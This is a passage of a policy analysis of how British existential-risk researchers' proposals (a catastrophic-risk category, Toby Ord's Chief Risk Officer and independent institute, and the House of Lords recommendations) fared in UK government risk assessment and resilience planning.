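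None of this justifies paragraph 39, because CSER did not need a figure as high as 1.17%. The lowest estimate in the table, the survey's figure for extinction by nuclear war, is still about 11 times the yearly threshold of 1 in 100,000. Sceptics may discount the survey because FHI ran it, but they would have to discount it heavily to call the risk too unlikely to plan for. The Cabinet Office could have defended its position better by arguing that nobody knows these probabilities well, or that a government can do little about some of the events, but paragraph 39 contains neither argument.

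### An objection from inside the field

Some of the sharpest criticism of categories like CSER's came from the same institutes. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer of FHI and Luke Kemp of CSER argued that the study of existential risk lacked sound methods and might even increase the danger. The September submission cites work by both. They mainly criticised what they call the techno-utopian approach, which judges a catastrophe mostly by the loss of a vast and technologically advanced future. They list the three-part classification as one of the few alternatives, but two of their arguments apply to any separate category.

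Cremer and Kemp think that the line between existential risks and other global catastrophes is arbitrary. To draw it, a researcher has to know whether a disaster would permanently change humanity's course, and they point out that economists struggle to forecast national output a year ahead. In practice, they say, researchers favour hazards for which they can fully describe how everybody dies. This makes AI rank higher and climate change lower, although the evidence on climate change is far better. Cremer and Kemp would rather ask how much any process adds to the overall chance of extinction, directly or indirectly.

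A somewhat arbitrary threshold for global catastrophes is acceptable, because the register already has several, such as the line between 1,000 and 1,001 deaths. The threshold is a number of deaths, which a department can compare with its own scenario. The existential category is harder to defend. CSER's definition, which comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, includes the loss of humanity's "potential for desirable future development", so civil servants would have to decide which futures are desirable. Cremer and Kemp seem right that this is no basis for an official assessment. The government would lose little by leaving out the existential category, because the global category already covers any existential catastrophe with mass deaths.

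Cremer and Kemp also argue that governments facing a frightening threat tend to claim emergency powers and then keep them, which they call the "stomp reflex". The United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the September 2001 attacks, and the act underpins much of the surveillance that followed. The threat of nuclear war led to unprecedented military secrecy and left the president with sole authority to launch nuclear weapons. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study which found that natural disasters killed more people where the executive had more emergency provisions, after allowing for the size of the disaster. If the threat is human extinction, almost any measure can look proportionate. Calling something a security threat also tends to shift responsibility for it from elected politicians towards military and intelligence officials.

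This worry has some merit in Britain, where the main assessment is a classified national security document. But adding a risk to the register gives ministers no new powers. Their emergency powers come from the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which the government was reviewing in the same consultation. Maas and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection. They urged caution about any change that gave ministers more emergency powers without more democratic oversight, and suggested citizens' assemblies to help decide which risks to reduce. Their safeguards would not cover plans that the public never sees, and the obvious remedy for that is to publish as much as possible.

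The two groups may not disagree much. Kemp and four of the September submission's authors later co-wrote *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (2025), which combines research on systemic sources of risk with research on worst cases.

### What became of the category

The UK Government's first reply, *Public Response to Resilience Strategy* (December 2021), is a four-page summary of 385 responses that does not mention catastrophic or existential risk. In a joint note from 2022, *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, the heads of CSER and CLTR, together with Toby Ord, asked for a longer horizon and better ways to categorise and compare risks, but not for the separate category CSER had proposed earlier.

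The public register uses "catastrophic" as the label for its highest impact score, which a scenario can reach with just over 1,000 deaths in the UK. CSER counts deaths worldwide, so a fair comparison has to adjust for the UK's share of the world's population, a little under 1%. Ten million deaths spread evenly around the world would include roughly 85,000 in the UK, still about 85 times the register's threshold.

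The same calculation supports the government's case for one entry, the pandemic scenario. The 840,000 British deaths in that scenario would correspond to about 100 million worldwide if other countries fared equally badly, which is a global catastrophe by CSER's lower threshold but not by its higher one. So the register already contains at least one risk of the kind CSER had in mind, under the same label as much smaller disasters.

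The government's internal planning has come closer to what CSER wanted. In a July 2025 progress report on its response to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, the government said that the Cabinet Office and the responsible departments had written an operational plan for each catastrophic risk. Each plan sets out roughly when the Cabinet Office should take over the response, who would do what, and which data they would need. The Cabinet Office and the departments also jointly chair boards for a number of these risks. The boards now meet more often, examine individual sectors' plans in more depth, and can pass problems up to a committee of ministers.

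Unlike the label on the register, this category affects how officials work. But the government selects the risks on a different principle. The progress report does not define "catastrophic", and its main examples of risks that need central leadership are pandemics and a national power outage. The glossary to the Cabinet Office's 2021 call for evidence defined a catastrophic risk partly as one that would need coordination and support from central government, and included severe flooding among its examples. A risk seems to qualify if one department could not cope with it alone. A national power cut would therefore qualify even if it lasted only days and affected no other country. A war between two distant countries that ruined harvests worldwide would be a global catastrophe, but the report does not show whether the government has a plan for one.

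The plans, as the government describes them, also begin only after something has gone wrong. In CSER's classification, they address mitigation and leave prevention to other policies. That is reasonable for a power cut but not for an existential risk, because nobody would be able to respond afterwards, which was the point of the submissions.

On the scale used here, the planning category counts as adopted in altered form, although the Cabinet Office was already promising bespoke plans for catastrophic risks two months before Maas and colleagues replied. They also asked for official definitions of global catastrophic and existential risk, but none of these later documents provides them, and the government has not published an answer to their argument about paragraph 39.

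Maas and colleagues also asked officials to consider existing vulnerabilities and the country's capacity to cope, not only likelihood. This request was less prominent but may yet have more success. By mid-2025 the UK government had started work with the Royal Academy of Engineering on a pilot to assess both the impact of a wider range of scenarios and the country's ability to respond to them. It was still recruiting academics and industry experts to advise on the method.

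## Future Proof and the proposal for a Chief Risk Officer and an independent institute

The Cambridge submissions covered which risks the government assesses and how it describes them. *Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and colleagues, 2021) addresses a different problem, which is that a better assessment is of little use if no official has to act on it. CLTR published the report in June 2021, three months after ministers promised a national resilience strategy. Half of it covers biosecurity and AI, and the rest covers how the government manages extreme risks and funds research on them.

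Sam Hilton contributed the risk management chapter of *Future Proof*, so its criticisms of the NSRA mostly repeat those in Hilton and Baylon's paper. The main remedy, including each official's salary, comes from Ord's *Proposal for a New ‘Three Lines of Defence’ Approach* (2021).

Ord and colleagues knew of nobody at the centre of government who had to check whether a department's plan for a risk would work. They thought departments managed ordinary risks quite well but neglected extreme ones, which always seem less urgent than day-to-day work. In the 2022 joint note, Ord and the heads of CLTR and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk added that governments tend to panic after a crisis and then lose interest. They also warned that confusion over who is in charge can waste the first days of an emergency.

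### The three lines in government

Ord adapts the "three lines of defence" model used by banks and other companies. One public body would own the risks, a second would oversee them, and a third would audit the other two.

Departments are the first line of defence. Ord wanted eight new Risk Ownership Units inside them to manage extreme risks day to day. Ministers would stay accountable for their departments' risks.

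| Unit | Where it would sit | Staff | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | business and energy department | 3 | £260,000 |
| Biological security | health department | 6 | £514,000 |
| Extreme climate change | business and energy, or environment | 3 | £259,000 |
| Defence and cyber security | Ministry of Defence | 3 | £272,000 |
| Electrical grid | business and energy, or Cabinet Office | 2 | £182,000 |
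| Research on extreme risks | UK Research and Innovation, the public research funder | 3 | £248,000 |
| Risk management | Cabinet Office or Treasury | 2 | £182,000 |
| International | Foreign Office | 2 | £172,000 |

The staffing doesn't closely follow Ord's estimates of existential risk. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at about 1 in 10 from AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 from climate change. Yet the AI and climate units are the same size, and electrical grid failure isn't on Ord's list of causes. This is defensible because the units cover global catastrophes as well as existential ones. For the same reason, an official could reject Ord's overall estimate of one in six and still see a use for most of the units.

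The second line is a Chief Risk Officer, the one person in government who would answer for risk as a whole. The officer would have a staff of ten in a new Office of Risk Management, which Ord would ideally have formed from the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office team then in charge of emergency planning. The Chief Risk Officer would assign risks to ministers, hold them to account for their plans and make sure the plans were adequate. The office would also run regular vulnerability assessments that considered how fast the harm would arrive.

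The Chief Risk Officer would report to both the Cabinet Secretary, who heads the civil service, and the chair of an Oversight Committee. Ord copied this arrangement from companies, where a chief risk officer gets much of their authority from reporting to both the chief executive and the chair of the board's risk committee. The comparison is limited because a company's board can dismiss its chief executive, while Ord's committee could not dismiss or overrule a minister. In practice, the Chief Risk Officer would depend on publicity and the Prime Minister's support, and Ord says the post would need strong political backing.

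Ord's *Three lines of defence*, submitted in evidence to the House of Lords, proposed a Deputy National Security Adviser for extreme risks, who would have had much the same role as the Chief Risk Officer and would also have taken charge of the NSRA.

The third line is a National Extreme Risks Institute, with 13 staff, outside government and accountable to Parliament. It would audit departments' preparations, write its own assessments of extreme risks, and publish a main report alongside each NSRA and each Spending Review. Its experts would have security clearance so that they could audit secret assessments, and an endowment would protect it from budget cuts. It would send its recommendations to the Chief Risk Officer, who would be responsible for carrying them out. Ord and colleagues wanted this second opinion, which they modelled on Switzerland's, to guard against groupthink and to find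 risks that no minister clearly owns.

In Ord's paper, the head of the institute also chairs the Oversight Committee. This seems to be a mistake, because the institute would then supervise the Chief Risk Officer, one of the people it audits. If the officer did badly, the institute would share the blame and have a reason to play down the failure. *Future Proof* allows a parliamentarian to chair the committee instead, which is better.

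Covid-19 is a useful test of the proposal. The health department was already responsible for pandemic risk, so a biological security unit would have added staff but perhaps no new ideas. A Chief Risk Officer could have asked why there was no plan for a lockdown, but the official assessment expected a new disease to kill at most 100 people, too few to justify planning one. The institute would have been the most likely to reject that estimate, because it would have made its own assessment and had no stake in the official one. It was therefore probably the most valuable part of the proposal, and it is also the part ministers have been least willing to accept.

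### What it would cost

Ord estimates that the package would cost £8.26 million. Of this, £4.12 million a year would pay for the three lines, which would employ 48 people in total. The units would receive about £2.1 million, and the Chief Risk Officer's office and the institute about £1 million each. The other £4.14 million is a fund the Chief Risk Officer would use to make the first changes.

The two documents differ on whether the fund is a yearly cost, and so do parts of the working paper. In the paper's summary, Ord describes only the £4.12 million as annual. Later in the paper, Ord and colleagues treat both sums as annual and round the total to £8.3 million a year. The higher figure is probably right, because most of the fund would go on salaries, including those of 16 AI specialists across government.

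*Future Proof* also lists several of the fund's projects as separate requests with their own prices, including a scheme to bring AI experts into government, so adding up the whole list would count about £3 million twice. A proposed regulator for defence software costs £538,000 a year in Ord's paper and £5 million in *Future Proof*, and neither document explains the difference.

These errors matter little to the case for the package. Ord and colleagues put the cost of Covid-19 at over £300 billion in 2020 alone, based on how far the forecast for the government's deficit rose that year. At £8.3 million a year, the new bodies would pay for themselves if they prevented one loss of that size every 36,000 years. The larger costs would come later, from strengthening the grid, research, and a national service to identify unknown pathogens in patients' samples. Ord gives no price for any of these.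 A good Chief Risk Officer would ask for all of them, and the Treasury would presumably have expected that.

Ord told the Lords that philanthropists might contribute about £5 million and that some 20 experts had expressed interest in working in the new bodies. This would have made them cheap and quick to set up. But the money and many of the staff would have come from the extreme-risk community, and researchers at FHI and CSER had already written the fund's project list. A national auditor must be independent of its donors as well as of ministers, so the offer would have needed safeguards to protect that independence.

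### Silos and accountability

Ord and colleagues themselves raise the objection that the new structure could become isolated from the rest of government. They reply that the problem is less a lack of coordination than a lack of clear accountability, and that the Oversight Committee would bring the three lines together. This explains why they would accept that risk, but bringing the new bodies together would not connect them to the rest of government.

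A better safeguard is Ord's rule that each unit must belong fully to its department and not act as an outpost of the Chief Risk Officer. But the staffing plan works against this rule, because three of the eight units have only three staff each: a head, an official who coordinates with the Chief Risk Officer's office, and an official who coordinates with the wider department. If a unit needs a full-time official to coordinate with its own department, it isn't very well embedded there.

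The other objection is that a strong central office would weaken departments' sense of responsibility. The UK government raised this concern in 2022, and in its July 2025 progress report it made a fuller case for leaving departments in the lead. It argued that departments have the expertise, tools and relationships with their sectors, and that if the Cabinet Office duplicated their work, it would be less clear who was dealing with whom. In a national power cut, for example, the energy department would work with the system operator to restore supply, while other departments dealt with the effects on hospitals and schools.

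This argument is stronger against the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, which had asked ministers to abolish the lead-department system for the largest emergencies, than against Ord, whose proposal keeps it. But Ord's proposal leaves unclear who would be to blame. Ministers would remain accountable for their own risks, while the Chief Risk Officer would have "overall responsibility" for managing risk and provide a "single point of accountability". If the next pandemic plan failed, a health secretary could point out that the Chief Risk Officer had approved it. Making the officer accountable only for whether each plan had been tested, and the minister for whether it worked, would avoid most of this ambiguity.

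Ord and colleagues offer no evidence that the three lines of defence model reduces losses, other than its wide use in industry. Finance is a slightly awkward example, because many banks had risk officers and auditors before the 2008 financial crisis.

### The smaller requests

*Future Proof* proposes spending £800,000 a year on a red team, a group that attacks a plan to find its weaknesses. Ord had budgeted for six cyber-security experts and some contractors, who would run exercises on a major cyber attack, a long failure of a large cloud provider, or the loss of the internet. Ord and colleagues added the release of a virus. They also warned that publishing a weakness in biosecurity could help an attacker, and that a team that did not understand its subject could leave officials falsely confident.

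Ord and colleagues also wanted the Treasury to give more weight to the future. The Green Book, the Treasury's guide to appraising public projects, discounts future costs and benefits by 3.5% a year, so £1 billion of damage in 30 years counts as about £360 million today. Part of the rate reflects a pure preference for having things sooner, which they would set at zero. They also wanted the rate to fall faster over long periods, and the Treasury to acknowledge that its formula does not work for major disasters. Economists discount the future partly because they expect people to be richer and an extra pound to matter less to them, but a catastrophe would leave people poorer, so the pound would matter more.

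The point about disasters is a good one, but a lower discount rate would do little for *Future Proof*'s case. At 3.5%, damage ten years away still counts for about 71% of its full value, so discounting can't explain why a government neglects a pandemic that might begin next year. The change would matter more for projects such as flood barriers, whose benefits arrive over many decades. The request soon dropped out of the debate on resilience. Ord and the others left it out of their 2022 joint note, and it is not among the Covid-19 Inquiry's recommendations on preparedness.

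Ord and colleagues wanted Britain to appoint its Chief Risk Officer and then persuade other countries to do the same. The officers would meet annually to compare their assessments. Ord and colleagues also proposed an international spending target for extreme risks and a treaty on risks to the future of humanity. By 2022 the treaty had become a long-term aim, and the joint note proposed starting with "light structures and processes" among a few willing countries.

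### A Head of Resilience

Penny Mordaunt, then Paymaster General, said in 2021 that the government needed to "follow and understand" what organisations like FHI were doing. The joint note said in 2022 that officials across Whitehall were exploring the three-lines model, though this claim came from people with an interest in making it.

In September 2022 the Cabinet Office split its emergency staff between a new Resilience Directorate, which took over preparation, and the COBR Unit, which took over response. The UK government later reported that the split had given both tasks more stability and capacity. This is a sensible answer to one of the failures Ord had described, because a flood or a strike should no longer pull officials away from preparing for a pandemic.

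The government also appointed a Head of Resilience, the closest it has come to a Chief Risk Officer. In its January 2025 reply to the Covid-19 Inquiry, the UK Government (2025) described the post's purpose as collaboration and coordination inside and outside government. The Head chairs a monthly board of director-grade senior civil servants from across departments. Decisions that need ministers go to a Cabinet committee on resilience, which a minister chairs.

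The reply mentions no power for the Head of Resilience to assign risks to ministers or hold them to account, and no independent reporting line. Ord and colleagues had argued that accountability was a bigger problem than coordination, but the government created a coordinator. The proposal for a Chief Risk Officer therefore counts as adopted in altered form, without most of what was new in it. The government appears not to have adopted the eight units. The nearest measure is a July 2025 promise to publish minimum expectations for every lead department.

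### The independent body

The idea of an independent institute gained a much more powerful advocate in July 2024, when the UK Covid-19 Inquiry made ten recommendations on preparedness. The last, as listed in *Inquiry Recommendations*, was for an independent body, set up by law, to advise on whole-system emergencies and assess how well the country had planned for them. The Inquiry wanted an interim version within a year. Its chair, Baroness Hallett, called this recommendation the most important of the ten, according to Markson (2025), in *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*.

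Ministers replied in January 2025 that independent advice was essential but they needed more time to decide how to get it. By July they had concluded that a new statutory body was unnecessary and offered expert panels instead. The UK Resilience Academy, a government training body that opened in April 2025, would convene the panels on instructions from the Cabinet Office.

| | Ord's institute | The Inquiry's body | The government's panels |
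|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | outside government, accountable to Parliament | independent, created by statute | convened for the Cabinet Office, with outside chairs |
| Subject | extreme risks, including those without an owner | whole-system emergencies | whole-system risks in the NSRA, one at a time |
| Work | its own risk assessments, audits of departments | strategic advice, assessment of planning and capacity | reviews of documents, interviews with officials |
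| Publication | a main report with each NSRA and Spending Review | not specified | findings and the government's response, unless classified |

The panels have moved slowly but seem to be going ahead. The Scottish Government's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry* (2026) records a pilot in December 2025, in which external experts carried out a structured review and wrote a report. The full programme was due to start in April 2026. That month, in an answer carried by Parallel Parliament's *UK Resilience Academy* (2026), the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis said that officials had developed the programme and that it would cover the most significant risks in the NSRA.

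A panel may well do some of the institute's work better, because the government can choose specialists for each risk, whereas Ord's institute would have had one expert on biosecurity and one on AI. But the panels begin with risks that the government has already identified as serious. Ord's institute would also have looked for risks that were missing from the assessment or that no minister was responsible for, and no panel has that job. This is a large omission for reformers whose main complaint is that officials leave out whole classes of event.

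The government considered the Inquiry's version of the institute but did not adopt it, though it did adopt the institute's auditing role in an altered form. The Inquiry deserves most of the credit for the panels, since Jarvis described them as the government's response to the Inquiry's recommendation.

The proposal for red teams followed a similar course. The Inquiry asked for teams from outside the civil service. Ministers agreed that red teams were useful but, as Markson noted, did not commit to using outsiders. In June 2026 the government told Parliament that it had a dedicated red-teaming capability in the Government Office for Science, as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026). Officials had planned it as a service for departments to use case by case, a looser arrangement than the standing team and frequent exercises proposed in *Future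 Proof*. The result is still fairly close to the original proposal, which counts as adopted in altered form.

The argument over who should be in charge has reopened. The House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (2026), published on 16 November, proposes a Cabinet minister responsible only for resilience, with a Chief Resilience Officer at the rank of permanent secretary, the most senior in a department. Adding a minister would fix the main weakness in Ord's design, because a Cabinet minister can challenge a colleague in a way that an official cannot. The committee also found dozens of committees, strategies and plans with "resilience" in the title, most of them unconnected to the others, so the government already has the kind of silos that Ord's critics worried a Chief Risk Officer would create.

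## The House of Lords report and the government's reply

The researchers' ideas had their fullest hearing in a House of Lords committee, which the Lords set up in October 2020 partly because Lord Rees had asked for one. Its chair, Lord Arbuthnot, told the Lords in January 2023 that the chaotic first response to Covid-19 had prompted Rees to approach "the powers that be" and suggest a special inquiry into how Britain assesses and plans for risk. Sam Hilton was working for Rees when the committee was set up.

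Three of the 12 members of the House of Lords committee declared ties to CSER. Rees was involved in research there, while Lord Browne, a former Defence Secretary, and Lord Triesman were visiting researchers. A fourth member, Lord Clement-Jones, joined the committee after reading Rees's book on the future of humanity, and hoped to examine existential risks from AI and other new technologies. In the 2023 debate, he described finding a more basic problem: officials rarely looked more than two years ahead and so missed even medium-term risks.

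### What the committee took from the researchers

The committee heard 85 witnesses. Three worked at CSER or FHI, and a fourth, Catherine Rhodes, had once run CSER. The others included one serving and two former chief scientific advisers, insurers, generals, a mountain rescuer and three novelists. CSER, Toby Ord and Hilton also sent written evidence.

CSER pointed out on its website that the committee had quoted the CSER researcher SJ Beard on how to study the future, and CSER's submission on the need for international agreements. It added that two of the committee's main recommendations, a Chief Risk Officer and a longer horizon, had appeared in recent reports by CSER and FHI. It did not say that the committee got the ideas from those reports.

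The citations suggest that Hilton may not have influenced the House of Lords committee. In its passages on risk assessment, the committee relied mostly on people with more standing in Whitehall. Sir Patrick Vallance, then the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, criticised the two-year horizon. Vallance and two predecessors, Sir Mark Walport and Sir John Beddington, all suggested using several scenarios for each risk, and engineers at Cambridge and Oxford proposed assessing vulnerability or the capacity to respond. The only existential-risk researcher quoted in these passages is Piers Millett of FHI, who said that people focus too much on likelihood and forget that some rare events are too damaging to ignore. Hilton had made most of these points too, but members who already agreed with Hilton had good reason to quote a chief scientific adviser instead.

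The committee also left out much of what the researchers wanted. None of its 30 recommendations mentions a category for global catastrophic or existential risks, the 1 in 100,000 threshold or the impact scale that stops at 5. The committee merged the separate oversight and audit bodies Ord had proposed into one office under a Chief Risk Officer. Nine of the recommendations are about local emergency partnerships or volunteers, which hardly appear in the researchers' proposals. The committee had concluded that the best answer to unpredictable risks was general resilience, meaning a society's ability to cope well with whatever happens, and it spent much of its effort on that.

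### Recommendation 19, item by item

Recommendation 19 covered most of the researchers' concerns about method in a nine-part plan to turn the NSRA into a "National Security Risk and Resilience Assessment". Ministers replied in March 2022 in the Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks*. The table splits the part on time horizons in two and grades what the government has done since, based on public documents.

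| Request | Reply in March 2022 | Uptake |
|---|---|---|
| Organise the assessment around common consequences, with a short list of the gravest risks | Officials already plan for common consequences; no answer on the list | Partly existing practice |
| Group risks by the kind of management they need | "Due consideration" after the next assessment | Considered but not adopted |
| Plot impact against vulnerability as well as likelihood | Consider it, and explain how scores already reflect vulnerability | Considered; related pilot from 2025 |
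| Several scenarios for a risk that could take different forms | Yes, where this reduces uncertainty and the response would differ | Adopted in altered form |
| Cascading scenarios, based on models of infrastructure | Exercises on linked risks, held after the assessment | Adopted in altered form |
| A five-year horizon, with yearly reassessment | Up to five years for some risks, two for attacks; continuous updates | Adopted in altered form |
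| A 15-year assessment of chronic, unpredictable, low-likelihood and the most significant risks | A separate method for chronic risks; nothing on 15 years | No commitment |
| Publish everything except where national security forbids it | Share information with those who need it | Adopted in altered form |
| Identify in advance the data that responders will need | A new National Situation Centre organises its data by risk | Adopted |
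| Put the assessment and the register on an interactive website | A digital assessment, and later a digital register | Adopted in altered form |

The request to group risks could have mattered a good deal to the reformers, though it looks minor. It came from Ortwin Renn, a German risk researcher who sorts risks into six classes named after Greek myths. "Damocles" covers events with high impact and low probability. "Pandora's box" covers events whose likelihood and impact are both uncertain and whose damage would be widespread, persistent and irreversible. Together, these two classes are fairly close to the category that CSER wanted. According to the House of Lords committee, Germany, the Netherlands and Switzerland already use versions of Renn's scheme. There is no public sign that the British government went beyond considering it.

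### Two years, five years and fifteen

Roger Hargreaves, who ran the Cabinet Office's emergency planning secretariat, defended the two-year horizon when the House of Lords committee began taking evidence. He argued that officials can describe a risk in more detail over a short period and are less sure how it will develop over a longer one. Vallance disagreed near the end of the inquiry: "If you take a two-year outlook, you get the wrong answer."

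The Cabinet Office took a middle position, extending the horizon to as much as five years "where appropriate" but keeping two years for malicious risks because it judged the uncertainty beyond that "unacceptably high". For accidents and natural hazards, this mostly restored the horizon that officials had dropped in 2019.

The argument about uncertainty has some merit for attacks, because a judgement about a terrorist group's intentions can go out of date when its leader dies, and some of the groups that will matter in five years may not exist yet. But the uncertainty is already large at two years. The committee noted that likelihood estimates can be uncertain by a factor of ten or more, especially for attacks. On the register's current scale, a tenfold uncertainty covers about a band and a half. The government tolerates this and shows it as a line on the chart, and it could draw a longer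 line for a five-year estimate.

Suppose that nobody will be able to carry out a certain attack for two years, and that experts put its yearly chance after that anywhere between 0.1% and 3%. The chance over five years is then between 0.3% and 8.7%, which could give a likelihood score of 2, 3 or 4. That range is a poor basis for ranking the attack against other risks, but it shows that somebody should be thinking about it. If the assessment looks only two years ahead, the chance is zero and the attack may never reach the list.

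The Cabinet Office's argument for a short horizon is a good one for comparing risks, which requires fairly precise estimates, but not for deciding which risks deserve any attention at all. For that decision, officials need only a rough idea of what could plausibly happen, and a short horizon excludes risks that might emerge later. They could score attacks over two years and still list those that might become possible within five or ten.

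Using two horizons also distorts comparisons between risks. An accident with a 2% chance each year has a 9.6% chance over five years and scores 4, while an attack with the same yearly chance scores 3 because it has only a 4% chance over two years. An attack scores a point lower than an equally likely accident roughly half the time, since five years is two and a half times as long as two. Vallance had already warned the committee that calculating likelihood differently for malicious and other risks could skew planning and funding. Plotting yearly chances, as the government did in the 2020 register, would remove this distortion.

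This does not answer the request for a 15-year assessment, because the committee wanted one for several kinds of risk, not just attacks. The estimated chance of a severe solar storm, for example, does not become much less certain as the horizon gets longer. Arbuthnot complained to the House of Lords that officials had changed the odds of a storm like the one in 1859 from 1 in 100 years to 1 in 200 because there had been none for over a century. But some revision was reasonable, because if the true rate were 1 in 100, a gap as long as the one since 1859 would occur only about one time in five. The change also does not affect the score, since the chance over five years is 4.9% at the old rate and 2.5% at the new one, and both score 3.

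A longer horizon would help more with infrastructure that wears out. The House of Lords committee was worried about ageing dams, bridges and power stations, and cited the 2018 bridge collapse in Genoa, which killed 43 people. Tim Stone, who chaired the Nuclear Industry Association, wanted a two-page summary, updated every year, of how much useful life the country's most important assets had left. The committee asked for a register of ageing infrastructure. Such a register would have been an easy way to start looking 15 years ahead, because engineers can inspect a bridge and estimate how fast it is deteriorating. The minister who replied to the 2023 debate could not commit to one, so uncertainty is probably not the only reason the government's assessments stop at five years.

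In the same House of Lords debate, Rees suggested planning perhaps 20 years ahead, because engineered pandemics and large cyber attacks were becoming more likely each year. Clement-Jones asked why the government would not look beyond five years. The minister agreed that the next five years were the main focus, expressed sympathy, and offered to discuss the matter later.

### Scenarios, vulnerability and cascades

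The Cabinet Office had agreed to use more than one scenario for a risk where the impacts and the response would differ. Disease clearly meets that test, since Covid-19 had just shown that a coronavirus and influenza require very different responses. The public register still has a single pandemic scenario, although the classified assessment may have more.

In July 2024, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended an approach to risk assessment that relies less on a single worst case. In its June 2025 update on that recommendation, the UK government promised to review the NSRA's method, starting late that year. The review would examine how to give "risk variations and additional scenarios" more prominence than they had under existing guidance. Ministers had accepted the principle of multiple scenarios more than three years before the update.

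Progress on vulnerability is harder to judge because the government has used the word differently. The Lords committee, like Hilton, meant the country's lack of preparation, but much of the work the UK government listed in June 2025 is about people who would suffer more than others in an emergency. A new expert panel advises on them, and a Risk Vulnerability Tool estimates their number for selected risks. This work can help a council decide whom to help first in a heatwave, but it would not reveal that Britain has no plan for a disease as lethal as the Black Death. The pilot with the Royal Academy of Engineering is much closer to the original request.

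In a review of the 2023 public register, Hall (2023) thought it reasonable to expect that the classified version includes a vulnerability profile. If it does, the government has a decent reason to keep parts of the profile secret, since a list of the attacks Britain is least prepared for would help an attacker, but that reason doesn't apply to volcanoes or solar storms.

Arbuthnot offered the House of Lords a simpler test for rare events: if one happened, would we want to be able to survive it? The test is useful because it doesn't require guessing tiny probabilities. But almost everyone would answer yes for almost any disaster, so it doesn't help the Treasury choose which ones to prepare for.

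The case for cascading scenarios has better evidence behind it than most of the others. Jim Hall, an Oxford engineer, told the House of Lords committee about tests on models of Britain's infrastructure, in which 40% of the simulated failures in the electricity system caused failures elsewhere. In another analysis, 15% of homes were at risk of flooding, but 60% depended on infrastructure that was at risk. Counting only the homes that could flood would therefore miss most of the households that a flood could affect.

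The committee wanted scenarios based on models like these inside the NSRA. The Cabinet Office offered to explore links between risks through exercises after each assessment was finished, too late for the results to affect its scores. By June 2025 the UK government had gone further. It had compared existing plans with the knock-on effects of major emergencies to find gaps, and had built a digital version of the assessment in which officials can analyse how risks connect, though only Cabinet Office teams could use it at that point. Ian Lisk, who chaired a partnership of public bodies that study natural hazards, had warned the committee that no country had solved this problem, so slow progress is not surprising.

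### The Academy's review and the longer register

Besides the Lords committee's advice on method, the government had the outside review that the Cabinet Office commissioned in January 2021. The Royal Academy of Engineering, which carried out the review, says it produced 13 recommendations. The Royal Geographical Society said the review covered "some of the core components" of the method, and held a discussion among its own risk specialists in response. The Cabinet Office called the review "semi-independent", presumably because it had commissioned the work itself.

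The minister told the Lords that the Academy's review dated from September 2021, about three months before the committee reported. The Academy did not publish a summary of the findings until April 2023, according to the University of Sheffield (2023), one of whose professors had led the work. The government had by then finished a new classified assessment in 2022, and it published the public register on 3 August 2023.

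The 2023 register listed 89 risks, up from 38 in 2020. Most of the increase probably came from disclosing known risks, not discovering new ones. The classified 2019 assessment already contained about 130 risks, so the government must have merged or left out most of them when it published 38. The minister had also promised that the new register would give more detail than earlier ones.

This partly answered the committee's complaint about secrecy. Its members had read the less secret of the two versions of the 2019 assessment and thought that much of it should be public. Lisk told the committee that some of the agencies responsible for checking the assessment lacked the security clearance to read all of it. But the committee also thought that the NSRA was too long to be useful, and Lord Ricketts, a former National Security Adviser, had found even a public register of 38 risks little help in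 deciding where to spend money. A register more than twice as long is more useful to a company checking its own plans against each risk, but less useful to a minister who has little time to read it.

The existential-risk researchers care more about which risks the register covers than about how many entries it has. A government can more than double the length of its list by splitting existing risks into narrower ones, without adding any risk on the scale that concerns CSER.

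### "Accepted in whole or in part"

In the January 2023 debate, the minister told the House of Lords that the government had accepted nearly all of the committee's recommendations "in whole or in part". This is defensible if taken literally. The Cabinet Office's reply accepted nine of the 30 recommendations outright, agreed with "the principle" of 18, left one to another review, and rejected two. The rejected recommendations were pay for volunteers who miss work during an emergency and a legal duty on infrastructure operators to publish audited continuity plans.

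But agreeing with a principle committed the government to very little. For example, it agreed with the principle behind an independent Office for Preparedness and Resilience, but the minister confirmed in the same debate that it had chosen not to create one. Some of the outright acceptances also committed it to little. Ministers agreed only to consider running a residential course for future leaders, which was all the committee had asked them to do.

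The record on recommendation 19 is weaker than the minister's summary suggests. The government changed half of the ten items in the table before adopting them, usually by narrowing them. It clearly adopted only the advance work on data, and the National Situation Centre had opened in September 2021, before the committee reported. Ministers did not commit to the 15-year assessment or the vulnerability matrix, the two items that would have done most for extreme risks.

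### Who deserves the credit

The Cabinet Office wrote that it had identified many of the committee's proposed improvements through its own reviews and other reports. Lord Robertson, a committee member and another former Defence Secretary, was unconvinced. He told the House of Lords that if officials had already known about the faults, they had not mentioned it during the inquiry, and that neither of the ministers who spoke to the committee had shown much urgency.

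Robertson was only partly right. Hargreaves had told the House of Lords committee that finding independent challenge was "probably our highest priority for the next round". Ministers had promised to review the NSRA's method in March 2021, while the committee was still taking evidence, and the Academy was already at work. The government's claim is therefore believable about outside experts, and fairly believable about multiple scenarios, which the government's own chief scientific adviser had raised.

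It is less convincing for the time horizon. Hargreaves defended a two-year horizon at the start of the inquiry, but by the time of its reply the government had accepted five years for most risks other than attacks. Vallance's opinion may have mattered more than the committee's, but Vallance gave it in answer to the committee's questions. The committee also advised two successive ministers in private on possible changes to the NSRA, so its influence may have begun before it published anything. Several hundred people contributed to the government's review of the method, so it is hard to trace any one change to a single source.

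The strongest evidence of the existential-risk researchers' influence concerns the origin of the inquiry. Rees proposed it, and Arbuthnot and the minister both publicly gave him credit for it. There is no comparable testimony that Hilton's paper or CSER's submission changed a particular rule in the assessment.

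## Requests for a long-term assessment and the Chronic Risks Analysis of 2025

The House of Lords committee wanted an assessment that looked 15 years ahead, but ministers never committed to one. CLTR soon asked for an assessment that looked even further ahead, in its response to the Resilience Framework, the government's strategy for emergencies up to 2030, published in December 2022.

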